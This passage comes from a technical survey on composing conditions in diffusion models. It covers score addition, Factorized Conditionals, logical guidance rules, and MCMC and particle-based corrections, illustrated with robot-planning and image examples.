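Double guidance is also approximate, because it evaluates the probability of $y^2$ at the mean of the plausible clean samples instead of averaging the probability over all of them. Zhao and colleagues note that this approximation becomes imprecise when the clean sample is very uncertain or difficult to estimate. Uncertainty is greatest at high noise, where the dependence is also strongest. Yang and Fukumizu derive an error bound that depends on the spread of the plausible clean samples, the errors of the diffusion model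 and the regressors, and the mismatch between the guidance weight and the label's true error variance.

In the Gaussian example, the variance of $u_2$ given the noisy point and $u_1$ is 0.08 at noise variance 0.1, 0.26 at 1 and 0.35 at 10. If the labels are exact, a constant weight, which assumes the same variance at every noise level, is therefore correct for at most one of these three. Label errors add the same amount to the variance at every level, so the mismatch matters less when those errors are larger.

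Zhao and colleagues avoid noisy labels by fine-tuning the diffusion model with reinforcement learning. The reward is the log-probability of the requested labels given the finished sample, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. For labels that depend only on the sample, the log-probabilities add correctly, and each label can come from a separate dataset. Zhao and colleagues prove that the optimal solution samples from the intended conditional distribution, so independence given the clean sample is enough in principle. But in Yang and Fukumizu's tests, this approach had a distance of 5.62 on the mixtures with dependent labels and succeeded on fewer than 20% of the molecules. Yang and Fukumizu suggest that it needs a stronger pretrained model than their data could provide, and that fine-tuning on mismatched pairs of labels may have harmed it.

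## When added scores provably give the intended result

To sample from a combination of densities, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that combination after noise. The trained models supply something else, the scores of densities that training noised separately, and the sampler combines those scores afterwards. For the product of two densities $q^1$ and $q^2$, Du and colleagues write out both versions. The sampler needs

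$$\nabla_{x_k}\log\int q^1(x_0)\,q^2(x_0)\,q(x_k\mid x_0)\,dx_0 ,$$

but adding the scores gives

$$\nabla_{x_k}\log\int q^1(x_0)\,q(x_k\mid x_0)\,dx_0+\nabla_{x_k}\log\int q^2(x_0)\,q(x_k\mid x_0)\,dx_0 .$$

The first formula multiplies the densities before integrating and the second multiplies them afterward, so they generally differ at any positive noise level. If the labels are independent given the clean trajectory and the rule also subtracts the unconditional score, the difference is the interaction term.

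Suppose one model's plans stop at 0 or 4 metres and another's stop at 0 or 2 metres, with equal probability in each case. Only a stop at 0 is possible under both, so adding noise to the product of their densities gives a single bell curve centred on 0. At high noise, the first model's score points towards 2 metres and the second's towards 1 metre, so their sum is zero near 1.5 metres rather than at 0. The mismatch also occurs for densities without gaps. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* that, for centred Gaussians, adding noise before taking the geometric mean gives a different result from adding it afterwards, unless all the Gaussians are identical.

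The plain product is also wrong at the start of sampling, when every noised density is nearly a standard Gaussian. The product of two standard Gaussians has half the variance of one, so the added scores do not match the noise the sampler starts from. Dividing the product by the unconditional density removes the extra Gaussian.

### Projective composition

A proof that addition works must first define the intended result. Bayes' rule supplies one definition, the distribution of training trajectories that have all the requested labels. Bradley and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover combinations absent from the data. For each model $p_i$, they choose a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts the features that model should control. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if

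$$\Pi_i\sharp\hat p=\Pi_i\sharp p_i\qquad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\Pi_i\sharp p$ is the distribution of the extracted features when $x$ comes from $p$.

For the delivery robot, $\Pi_1$ might extract the average speed and $\Pi_2$ the shortest distance to the marked zone. A projective composition would have the same distribution of speeds as plans generated for "fast" alone and the same distribution of distances as plans generated for "safe" alone. The definition does not specify how speed and distance vary together, so many distributions may qualify. If two models fix the robot's stopping point at different places, no distribution qualifies.

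### Factorized Conditionals

Bradley and colleagues then give a condition under which added scores produce a projective composition. Divide the entries of $x$ into non-overlapping blocks $M_b,M_1,\dots,M_n$, and choose a background distribution $p_b$. The distributions are Factorized Conditionals if

$$p_i(x)=p_i(x_{M_i})\,p_b(x_{M_i^c}),\qquad p_b(x)=p_b(x_{M_b})\prod_{i=1}^n p_b(x_{M_i}),$$

where $M_i^c$ contains every entry outside $M_i$. One can draw a sample from $p_i$ by drawing from the background and overwriting block $M_i$. The blocks must also be independent of one another in the background. A two-armed robot could satisfy the definition if the background shows both arms at rest, one model moves only the left arm and the other moves only the right.

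The composition has the same form as the Bayes composition, with $p_b$ in place of the unconditional density. In each ratio $p_i(x)/p_b(x)$, everything outside $M_i$ cancels, which leaves $p_i(x_{M_i})/p_b(x_{M_i})$. The denominators then cancel the matching factors of the background, and the composed density is

$$p_b(x_{M_b})\,p_1(x_{M_1})\,p_2(x_{M_2})\cdots p_n(x_{M_n}).$$

Each block now has the distribution that its own model gives it, which makes the result a projective composition.

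Diffusion adds independent noise to every entry, so independent blocks stay independent, and the noised distributions are still Factorized Conditionals with the same blocks. Because the noise acts on each block separately, composing the noised distributions gives the same product of noised blocks as composing the clean distributions and then adding noise. An ordinary diffusion sampler with exact scores therefore draws from the intended distribution.

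The guidance for condition $i$ is then zero outside $M_i$, so no condition affects another's features. In the Gaussian example with correlation 0.8, a request for the first feature also shifted the second. The guidance terms of Factorized Conditionals are perpendicular, but Bradley and colleagues show that perpendicular guidance alone is a weaker property, because Factorized Conditionals also require the background to split into independent blocks. A user does not need to know the blocks, because the sampler adds the scores in the same way whatever they are.

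The result also holds if the blocks appear only after a rotation of the variables, because rotation does not change the distribution of Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. In the Gaussian example, rotating and rescaling the two features gives their sum and difference, which are independent. Adding the scores for a requested sum and a requested difference would therefore give exactly the intended result at every noise level. This fails for requested values of $u_1$ and $u_2$, because each request changes both the sum and the difference.

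If some other smooth invertible change of variables turns the distributions into Factorized Conditionals, Bradley and colleagues prove only that the composed density is correct at zero noise. A diffusion sampler may not reach it. In an example they constructed, the correct result has four equally likely clusters, but an ordinary sampler almost entirely missed two of them even with exact scores.

Trained image models gave a similar result for colours. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or gray ones. In the red, green and blue channels of an image, yellow differs from the gray background mainly in blue. The theory predicts that sampling will work for a second colour that leaves the blue channel like the background, as blue, cyan and magenta approximately did in these images. Linear transformations relate all the colours, so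 every pair should compose at zero noise, but more elaborate samplers still failed on the other pairs.

### Three experiments with placed objects

Bradley and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects, to test how much the background matters. They trained models to place an object at a given location, then added the scores for up to nine locations. They used no extra guidance weight.

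| Training images for each condition | Background | Result of adding scores |
|---|---|---|
| One object at the given location | Empty scene | Several objects appear correctly; quality falls as the number grows |
| One object at the given location | Unconditional model: one object at a random location | Fails, often producing no objects |
| One object at the given location and 0–4 others | Unconditional model: 1–5 objects at random locations | Can produce more than five objects, with artefacts at large numbers |

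The first setting roughly satisfies the definition because each model changes only the pixels around its location. But objects cast shadows on one another and may overlap, and these interactions matter more as more objects are added to the scene.

The second setting uses the same conditional distributions and changes only the background. A calculation by Bradley and colleagues shows why this change alone makes the composition fail. Suppose each of $n$ conditions sets a different entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0, and the background is the unconditional distribution, an equal mixture of the $n$ conditional ones. If we request all $n$ conditions, by symmetry we can consider points where every entry has the same value $\alpha$. The conditional densities are all equal there, so they also equal the unconditional density, and every ratio in the composition is 1. This leaves only the unconditional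 density, which among these points is highest at $\alpha=1/n$. A request for nine objects would produce about a ninth of each. With an all-zero background, the same calculation gives $\alpha=1$.

The third setting also uses the unconditional model but succeeds in part, because crowded scenes make it resemble a background with independent blocks. Suppose that each of $n$ entries is 1 with probability $r$, independently, and that each condition sets one entry to 1 without changing the others. The unconditional distribution is the average of the conditional ones. Its expected squared relative difference from the independent background is

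$$\frac{1-r}{nr},$$

which is 0.26 for nine entries and 0.023 for a hundred when $r=0.3$. The unconditional model can therefore serve as the background if many features vary independently and one condition hardly alters the whole.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) found that success in generating images of rooms similarly depended on whether the objects occupied separate regions. When the training images included the requested pairs, added scores usually combined a couch with a painting on the wall, but often failed to combine a couch with a coffee table, which needs the same floor space. The paper also found that learned scores can fail outside the training data even for exact Factorized Conditionals, so the theorem does not protect against estimation error.

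### What division by the unconditional density cannot supply

The usual rule for planners takes the unconditional model as the background, which imposes a limit on what guidance can do. The unconditional density is an average over trajectories with and without the label, so

$$q(x_k)\ge q(y^1)\,q(x_k\mid y^1),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{q(x_k\mid y^1)}{q(x_k)}\le\frac{1}{q(y^1)} .$$

If half the recorded runs have the label "fast", requesting it can at most double the relative density of any trajectory. Multiplying by the density for the second condition gives

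$$\frac{q(x_k\mid y^1)\,q(x_k\mid y^2)}{q(x_k)}\le\frac{q(x_k\mid y^2)}{q(y^1)} .$$

At zero noise, the composition gives zero density to any trajectory that is impossible under either condition. Dividing by the unconditional density cannot change this, because that density is an average of the conditional densities and so cannot be arbitrarily small relative to them. This bound does not hold when $p_b$ describes empty scenes, because that distribution is not an average of the conditional ones. The pixels of an object may then be a million times more likely under $p_i$ than under $p_b$.

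If the labels are exact and no trajectory in the data has both, Bayes' rule does not define the requested distribution. According to Bradley and colleagues, the mistake behind the request is to imagine an unconditional distribution that includes the combination, when the model never encountered such a distribution.

### One hundred trajectories

A combination that is rare but present causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose only two of the delivery robot's 100 recorded trajectories are both fast and safe. A trajectory gets the label for a condition with probability 0.95 if it meets the condition and 0.05 if it doesn't. The errors in the two labels are independent, so the probability that a trajectory gets both labels is the product of the separate probabilities.

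| Trajectories | Number | Likelihood of both labels | Share after composition | Share with doubled weight | Share if each group had 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and safe | 2 | 0.9025 | 28% | 88% | 90% |
| Fast and unsafe | 48 | 0.0475 | 36% | 6% | 5% |
| Slow and safe | 48 | 0.0475 | 36% | 6% | 5% |
| Slow and unsafe | 2 | 0.0025 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Each group's composed share is its number of trajectories multiplied by its likelihood, then rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. The fast and safe group gets $2\times0.9025=1.805$ out of a total of 6.37, or 28%. With 25 trajectories in each group, it gets 90%. The labels are exactly independent given the clean trajectory in both cases, so the shortfall comes entirely from the proportions in the data. Joint conditioning with the same imperfect labels would also give 28%, because 28% is correct under Bayes' rule.

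Testing the conditions one at a time would not reveal the problem. Requesting "fast" alone gives 95% fast trajectories, and requesting "safe" alone gives 95% safe ones. When a user requests both, only 64% of trajectories are fast and 64% are safe. This result is correct under Bayes' rule, but it is not a projective composition because both shares fall below 95%. With equal groups, speed and safety are independent in the dataset, the distributions are Factorized Conditionals, and both shares stay at 95% for the combined request.

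A higher guidance weight $\omega$ raises the likelihoods to the power $\omega$. The ratio of fast and safe trajectories to fast and unsafe ones becomes

$$\frac{2}{48}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{\omega}=\frac{19^{\omega}}{24},$$

which is 0.79 at weight 1 and 15 at weight 2. Doubling the weight thus raises the requested share from 28% to 88%. More accurate labels would help too. With likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.01, the share would be 67% at the ordinary weight. If the data contained no fast and safe trajectories, though, the share would be zero at every weight.

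These figures are for the density at zero noise, and a sampler would not reproduce them exactly. Razafindralambo and colleagues point out that guidance with a raised weight only approximates its target distribution, again because noising and multiplying do not commute. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of learning from two examples what a fast and safe run looks like.

### AND, OR and NOT

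Besides conjunctions, planning requests can include disjunctions, such as having a robot reach either of two doors, and negations, such as having it avoid a region for which the data contain only positive examples. LogDiff, a system by Alesiani and colleagues, has a rule for each of these operators. Let $\pi_i=q(y^i\mid x_k)$ be the probability that the clean sample behind $x_k$ meets condition $i$, and let $s_i=\nabla_{x_k}\log\pi_i$ be its guidance.

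| Request | Guidance | Requirement at each noise level |
|---|---|---|
| $y^1$ AND $y^2$ | $s_1+s_2$ | Independent given $x_k$ |
| $y^1$ OR $y^2$ | $\dfrac{\pi_1s_1+\pi_2s_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2}$ | Mutually exclusive |
| $y^1$ OR $y^2$ | $\dfrac{\pi_1(1-\pi_2)s_1+\pi_2(1-\pi_1)s_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2-\pi_1\pi_2}$ | Independent given $x_k$ |
| NOT $y^1$ | $-\dfrac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}\,s_1$ | No relation to another condition |

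Each rule is the gradient of the request's log-probability. For NOT, the probability is $1-\pi_1$, whose log-gradient is $-\nabla\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)$. Since $\nabla\pi_1=\pi_1s_1$, this is the expression in the table. For mutually exclusive alternatives, the probabilities add, and the guidance is an average of the two terms weighted by each alternative's current probability. Neither OR rule is exact when two conditions can occur together but are dependent given $x_k$.

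The baseline follows earlier practice and uses constant weights, subtracting $s_1$ for NOT and taking half of each term for OR. LogDiff gives a noisy plan a NOT weight of 0.01 if the plan has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, and a weight of 9 if the chance is 90%. The baseline uses a weight of 1 in both cases.

Alesiani and colleagues compared the methods on coloured handwritten digits and images of simple three-dimensional shapes. They scored each method by the percentage of generated images that satisfied the request according to a separate classifier.

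| Request | Digits, constant weights | Digits, LogDiff | Shapes, constant weights | Shapes, LogDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 99.5 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 96.4 |
| OR, mutually exclusive | 77.0 | 98.0 | 63.3 | 94.3 |
| OR, independent | 76.7 | 97.2 | 74.4 | 96.0 |
| Five AND/OR operators | 75.2 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 87.6 |

Requests that contain OR improved the most. With constant weights, a request for one of two colours could produce a blend, such as orange for "red or yellow". Raising the guidance weight also reduced the variety of the images. For AND requests, the formulas are identical, and the scores were identical too.

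Constant weights did slightly better on NOT, perhaps because they push away from the unwanted attribute even when it is already unlikely. That push can reduce quality. On photographs of faces, LogDiff satisfied 80% of NOT requests and the baseline 75%. LogDiff's images were also closer to real ones, with a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 23.6, compared with 32.9 for the baseline.

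LogDiff has to estimate each $\pi_i$ from noisy samples, for example with a classifier, and the NOT rule can magnify the errors. Estimating $\pi_i$ as 0.95 instead of 0.90 raises the weight from 9 to 19. The rules also don't make AND correct when the conditions are dependent. One could treat the pair as a single variable with four mutually exclusive values, such as "fast and safe" and "fast and unsafe", but the model would then need a score for each value, and so training data labeled for both conditions.

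### What trained networks learn

The theorems assume exact scores. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) examines whether trained networks learn the structure that the theorems require. Its models receive all the requested locations at once, so the experiments concern joint conditioning. Bradley proves that a conditional distribution splits into independent blocks, each controlled by one condition, if and only if the score at each pixel depends only on the pixels in its block and on that block's condition.

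Three models with the same architecture learned from the same CLEVR images of one to three objects, but each model's labels described the objects' locations differently.

- A grid marking every object allowed the model to generalise to seven objects.
- A grid marking one randomly chosen object allowed only two.
- A list of the coordinates of every object allowed three, the largest number in training.

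These limits are generous because Bradley counted a model as able to generate a given number of objects if it sometimes did so correctly. At high noise, the successful model's scores depended mainly on nearby conditions, while the other two models' scores were unaffected by relevant conditions or affected by distant ones. At low noise, all three models' scores depended little on the conditions and served to refine local detail.

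Bradley then rebuilt the second model so that its scores had to be local, and trained it on the same images with the same labels. The rebuilt model reached nine objects. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of the three models because it changes the proposed cause directly. It shows that training on images that can be separated into regions is not enough to make a network learn separable guidance.

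In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, Bradley found little of this structure in the pixels. When the prompt described a horse, a dog and a cat in different places, each word influenced the whole image almost uniformly, and the model rarely put all three animals in the requested places. Inside the network, the effects of concepts from the same category, such as two animals, were about 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar as the effects of concepts from different categories. The ratio in the pixels was 1.42, so the evidence for better separation inside the network is modest. Even a perfect set of internal features would have to change with the noise level, because noise added to pixels does not act as independent noise on the features.

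### Which proofs apply to trajectories

The ceiling on guidance and the LogDiff rules apply unchanged to trajectories, since neither depends on how $x$ is laid out. So a planner can use the NOT rule to avoid a zone if it can estimate, from a noisy plan, the probability of entering that zone. The AND rule still requires the conditions to be independent given the noisy plan.

The Factorized Conditionals theorem is much harder to use. Each of the robot's states physically depends on the one before it, so the first and second halves of a plan cannot serve as independent blocks. Conditions such as return and safety usually depend on many time steps, and often on the same ones. If the unconditional model is the background, the theorem also requires the blocks to be independent in the dataset, so it does not cover the delivery robot, whose speed and safety are correlated.

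Whether the theorem applies can depend on what the model denoises. Suppose a robot on a line takes two steps, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One condition requires $a_1=1$ and the other requires $a_2=1$. If a policy denoises the steps, the distributions are Factorized Conditionals. At noise variance 1, the guidance at the origin is $(1,0)$ for the first condition and $(0,1)$ for the second, and their sum, $(1,1)$, is the correct guidance for both conditions together.

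If a planner instead denoises the positions after each step, $a_1$ and $a_1+a_2$, the guidance becomes $(1,\,0.5)$ for the first condition and $(-0.33,\,0.67)$ for the second. Their sum is $(0.67,\,1.17)$, but the correct guidance is $(1,2)$. The change from steps to positions is invertible, so the composition is still correct at zero noise. But the change isn't a rotation, so the guarantee for the sampler no longer holds. Working with actions restores the guarantee only if the recorded actions are independent. If a driver brakes after going too fast, for example, the second action depends on the first.

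A block can also span the whole trajectory. In *Learning to Be Different*, Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to move a point across a square, using the weighted sum of two networks as its noise prediction. A penalty on overlap between the networks' outputs led one to control horizontal motion and the other vertical motion. A single network could then solve purely horizontal or vertical problems. The success rate on these rose from 16% without the penalty to 97% at the best setting. Applying the same network along each axis solved 99% of three-dimensional problems at the strongest penalty and none without it.

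The components separated less cleanly on robot tasks. In simulated kitchen tasks with four component networks, one controlled the mobile base and another the gripper, but several still shared the arm. On a different set of 25 manipulation tasks, a moderate penalty raised the success rate of an eight-component policy from 15.5% to 19.0%, but the strongest penalty lowered it to 8.7%. Laprevotte and colleagues explain that robot action dimensions are coupled, so accurate denoising sometimes needs several components to act on the same dimensions. Their components learn together and do not represent separate requests, and they state that the guarantees of projective composition would require further assumptions about the distributions.

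## Experiments where the true combined distribution is known

If a user asks a planner for a run that is both fast and safe and gets one that is neither, the sampler may have combined accurate scores incorrectly, or the learned scores may have been inaccurate. The failed plan alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers can find out by testing the sampler on artificial distributions, where they can calculate the scores exactly and compare its output with samples from the true combination. A failure that occurs even with exact scores is sampling error, and one that occurs only with learned scores is estimation error.

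Soiffer and colleagues write the split as an inequality. Let $P^\star$ be the intended combination of the true densities, $P_\theta$ the same combination of the densities that the network has learned, and $\tilde P$ the distribution that the sampler actually produces. For any distance $d$ between distributions,

$$d(\tilde P,P^\star)\;\le\;\underbrace{d(\tilde P,P_\theta)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{d(P_\theta,P^\star)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

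With exact scores, the second term is zero, so the measured distance is sampling error alone. With learned scores, the right-hand side is only an upper bound on that distance, because the two errors can partly cancel. When they do, a better sampler can increase the measured distance.

### A theorem for Gaussians

Take several Gaussians centred at zero with variances $v_a$, raise their densities to powers $w_a$, and multiply. The result is another Gaussian, with variance

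$$v_{\text{true}}=\Big(\sum_a \frac{w_a}{v_a}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Soiffer and colleagues prove that when the powers sum to one, a deterministic sampler that adds the exact scores ends at a different variance,

$$v_{\text{sampler}}=\prod_a v_a^{\,w_a}.$$

In the proof, the combined model's log-variance changes at every moment of denoising at the weighted average of the separate models' rates, so it ends at the weighted average of their final log-variances. The same result holds in several dimensions if the covariance matrices commute.

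For variances of 0.1 and 10 with powers of one half, the true variance is $2/(10+0.1)=0.198$, but the sampler gives $\sqrt{0.1\times10}=1$, about five times too large. With variances of 0.01 and 100, the result is fifty times too large. Smaller steps do not help, because the theorem already assumes infinitely small ones. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives about 0.47 in the first example, which is closer but still more than twice the true variance.

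### Markov chain Monte Carlo at each noise level

The sum of the scores becomes more accurate as the noise falls, but this doesn't correct the errors made in earlier steps. Trojan, Fearnhead and Nemeth (2024), in *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC*, trace the problem to the denoising step, which assumes that adding noise turns each density in the sequence into the next. This is not true of the combined densities.

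Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does not need it. This family of methods draws from a density by making many small random moves, and the simplest versions require only the score. At each noise level, the added scores are the exact score of some density, namely the combination of the noised densities. It differs from the noised target at intermediate levels but equals the target at zero noise. Du and colleagues therefore treat these densities as stepping stones:

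1. Draw a sample of pure noise.
2. At the current noise level, repeat the move $x\leftarrow x+\delta\,s(x)+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\xi$ several times, where $s$ is the added score, $\delta$ a small step size and $\xi$ fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Lower the noise level slightly and continue from the same point, until the noise reaches zero.

This move, called a Langevin step, is nearly the same as repeating an ordinary denoising step at the same noise level, so existing code needs little change. Du and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the sample momentum so that it travels further between random changes of direction.

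Moves of finite size leave a small error. The Metropolis correction removes it by sometimes rejecting a move, with a probability that depends on the ratio of the densities at the new and old points. An ordinary diffusion model supplies only the gradient of the log-density, which is not enough to compute that ratio. Du and colleagues trained networks that output an unnormalised log-density instead, at twice the memory and computation. Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, kept the ordinary network and integrated its score along a path between the two points:

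$$\log\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\approx\int_x^{x'} s(z)\cdot dz .$$

If the learned score is not an exact gradient, its integral depends on the path. In a test on a two-dimensional Gaussian, the integral had a median error of 7.1%, compared with 8.4% for a network that output the log-density directly.

Both groups tested their samplers on the product of two distributions in the plane, a ring of eight clusters and a narrow strip that covers two of the clusters. The table shows results from Sjöberg and colleagues for ordinary score networks, averaged over ten training runs. Lower is better in every column.

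| Sampler | Negative log-likelihood | 2-Wasserstein distance | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 8.15 | 5.80 | 0.11 |
| HMC, no correction | 5.77 | 3.39 | 1.19 |
| HMC, corrected along a straight path | 4.07 | 2.68 | 9.56 |
| HMC, corrected along the sample's own path | 4.07 | 2.94 | 1.48 |

The correction clearly improves the log-likelihood, which hardly varied between runs. The improvement in distance is less certain because the distance had a standard deviation of about 1. The last version needs little extra computation because it reuses scores that HMC has already calculated.

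To test whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement, Du and colleagues trained a model with more noise levels, so that ordinary denoising used as much computation as MCMC. The average log-likelihood of its samples under the true product rose from −6.47 to −2.92, while uncorrected HMC reached 2.40. Sampling error therefore caused much of the original failure. These experiments used learned scores, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining error came from estimation. MCMC also failed when the two distributions did not overlap.

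On images with five requested cube positions, uncorrected Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) raised the accuracy of an ordinary score network from 57.4% to 62.3%. A network that output log-densities reached 72.7% with corrected HMC. Du and colleagues report that the more sophisticated samplers can take five times as long as ordinary denoising. At that rate, Decision Diffuser would take more than six seconds per plan instead of 1.26.

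Planners with several possible routes also need to produce the right proportion of plans for each. Trojan and colleagues tested a similar requirement on a statistics problem. They divided 2,000 data points into four parts, inferred three unknown averages from each part, and multiplied the four resulting distributions. The true combined distribution has six equally likely peaks, one for each ordering of the averages. Diffusion models with MCMC at each noise level recovered the positions and weights of the peaks with a discrepancy of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the best of five other methods. But the training also used the exact gradient of each log-density at the sampled points, which recorded trajectories do not include.

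### Weighted particles

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the ordinary denoising steps and correct the results by weighting them. The name refers to a formula that connects weighted random paths with a differential equation. The method works on a group of samples, called particles:

1. Start $K$ particles from pure noise with equal weights.
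2. Move each particle one denoising step with the added scores and fresh noise.
3. Multiply its weight by a factor that makes up for the difference between the density the moves produce and the combined density at the new noise level.
4. Copy particles with high weights and discard those with low weights. Fresh noise separates the copies in later steps.
5. At zero noise, draw one particle from the group.

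The weights need no further network evaluations. For two conditions with a guidance weight of one, the logarithm of a particle's weight changes at the rate

$$\beta\;\nabla\log q(y^1\mid x_k)\cdot\nabla\log q(y^2\mid x_k),$$

apart from a constant shared by all particles, where $\beta$ is the rate at which the training process adds noise. Particles gain weight where the two guidance terms agree and lose it where they oppose each other. For Factorized Conditionals, whose guidance terms are perpendicular, the weights never change. Soiffer and colleagues prove that the corrected and ordinary samplers are then identical.

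Both corrections target the combined density at zero noise. This density equals the true joint conditional whenever the labels are independent given the clean trajectory, so with an accurate correction the labels don't also have to be independent given the noisy trajectories. In the earlier Gaussian example with soft labels, an accurate correction would bring the average result for the request $(1,1)$ from 0.75 to the correct 0.64 in each feature. It would not help in the wet-floor example, where the labels remain dependent even when the actions are known exactly.

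Particles are difficult to use in high dimensions. When Skreta and colleagues applied the method to the image generator SDXL, the weights varied so much that nearly all the images in a batch were near-copies of each other. To address this, they either kept only one image from each batch of 64, or weakened the weights and resampled during only part of the process. On eight prompts that asked for two objects in different colours, the score from an automated checker rose from 0.16 to 0.27 with the first approach and 0.28 with the second. The corrected samplers also used a lower guidance weight, 5.5 instead of 7.5, so resampling was not the only change.

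### Four combinations of Gaussians

Soiffer and colleagues designed an experiment that varies the two kinds of error separately. Condition 1 is a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and condition 2 has these variances swapped. The sampler adds their scores and subtracts the score of a base distribution, which has the same variance in both directions. The four cases differ only in the base distribution. The last two columns show results for exact scores, derived from the Gaussian theorem and from a similar calculation for a sampler with fresh noise.

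| Base variance | Factorized? | Target relative to training data | True variance | Deterministic sampler | Sampler with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Inside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | No | Inside | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | Yes | Outside | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | No | Outside | 5.24 | 9.09 | 8.56 |

With a base variance of 10, condition 1 changes only the vertical direction and condition 2 only the horizontal, so the distributions are Factorized Conditionals. With a base variance of 20, each condition changes both directions. With a base variance of 1, the distributions are Factorized Conditionals again, but the target extends into the corners of the plane, where there is little training data. About 12% of the target's samples have both coordinates above 3 in absolute value, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the samples from either condition.

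The experiment used fresh noise and measured the sliced 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance over many one-dimensional projections. The figures below are averages over 30 training runs, and the results for one particle are without correction.

| Case | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles | Learned scores, 1 particle | Learned scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
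| Factorized, inside | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Not factorized, inside | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Factorized, outside | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| Not factorized, outside | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

The network for the learned scores was trained on 10,000 samples. In the hardest case, exact scores without correction give a distance of 0.64, which matches the difference between the calculated standard deviations, $\sqrt{8.56}-\sqrt{5.24}$. Correction with 256 particles reduces the distance to 0.08, about what we would expect between two sets of 5,000 samples from the target, so it removes nearly all the sampling error.

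With learned scores, the same correction raises the distance from 0.85 to 2.83. The reason is clearest in the factorized case outside the data, where exact scores would leave all the weights equal, so any resampling must come from errors in the learned scores. Even four particles increase the distance there from 0.39 to 1.18. The weights favour particles where the network is wrong, and a larger group contains more such particles to copy. This happened even though Soiffer and colleagues capped the size of each weight update.

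When the target lies within the training distribution but the distributions are not factorized, the correction still helps a well-trained network. With only 100 training samples, however, using 256 particles increases the distance from 0.45 to 0.62, so poor score estimates can make the correction harmful even in this setting.

Soiffer and colleagues also trained a separate network for each distribution. In the factorized case outside the training data, the distance rose from 0.39 to 0.76 without correction and from 2.82 to 4.74 with 256 particles. They suggest that sharing one network across the conditions implicitly regularizes it, which limits estimation error outside the training data. If so, adding the scores of independently trained policies carries an extra risk, although separate networks did better in one of the mixture tests described below.

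The two outside cases are harsher than the usual rule for planners. When the base is an unconditional model, the density for one condition can exceed the base density only by a fixed factor. The ratio of a Gaussian with variance 10 to one with variance 1 grows without limit away from the centre, so a base that narrow could not be the unconditional model. The narrow base does fit the application that motivated the experiment, in which the base describes untreated cells and each condition describes the effect of one drug.

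### Mixtures and furnished rooms

Another test by Soiffer and colleagues is closer to a planner with several routes. The base distribution has six equally likely clusters, each condition allows four of them, and two clusters satisfy both. Without correction, the distance is 1.21 with exact scores and 1.17 with scores learned from 10,000 samples, so most of the error comes from the sampling procedure rather than from learning the scores. Correction with 256 particles reduces the distance to 0.08 with exact scores and 0.14 with learned scores, so it removes most of the error even when the scores are learned.

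In another mixture, the two conditions have different clusters, and the base is the average of the two conditional distributions, as an unconditional model would be. The target lies between the clusters, where all the training distributions have low density.

| Particles | Exact scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.21 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| 64 | 1.55 | 2.40 |
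| 256 | 1.47 | 2.67 |

With learned scores, using a few particles reduces the distance and adding more increases it again, though 256 are still better than one. The best number of particles depends on how accurate the scores are. Someone who knows the true distribution can choose that number from such a table, but the user of a planner would have to find it by trial. This is also the test in which separate networks did better, reaching 1.36 with 256 particles.

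The room experiment repeats the design with images generated by a text-to-image model. In the inside setting, the base images are split equally among an empty room, a couch alone, a second object alone and both objects. The second object is a painting in one version and a coffee table in the other. In the couch condition, 49% of images show the couch alone and 49% show both objects, and the condition for the second object is similar. Multiplying the two conditions' proportions of images with both objects and dividing by the base proportion gives $0.49\times0.49/0.25\approx0.96$, so a correct sampler should produce both objects in 96% of its samples.

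Uncorrected samples usually combined the couch with the painting but often failed to combine it with the table, and some furniture was warped. With 16 particles, both pairs appeared together. This agrees with the Gaussian results, but the evidence is example images, with no measured success rate.

The outside setting is harder to interpret. The base is 95% empty rooms, each condition is 95% rooms with its own object alone, and every other class has a share of about 1.7%. These proportions imply that about 99% of correct samples contain a single object, although Soiffer and colleagues state that the target still consists almost entirely of rooms with both objects. Rooms with both get a relative weight of $0.017\times0.017/0.017=0.017$, while rooms with only the couch get $0.95\times0.017/0.017=0.95$, and so do rooms with only the second object. The samples mostly showed objects alone, and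 the couch and table never appeared together, but this is not evidence that the sampler failed. The warped furniture is better evidence of estimation error, and in the couch-and-painting version it became worse with 16 particles.

### A conjecture about sampling-time corrections

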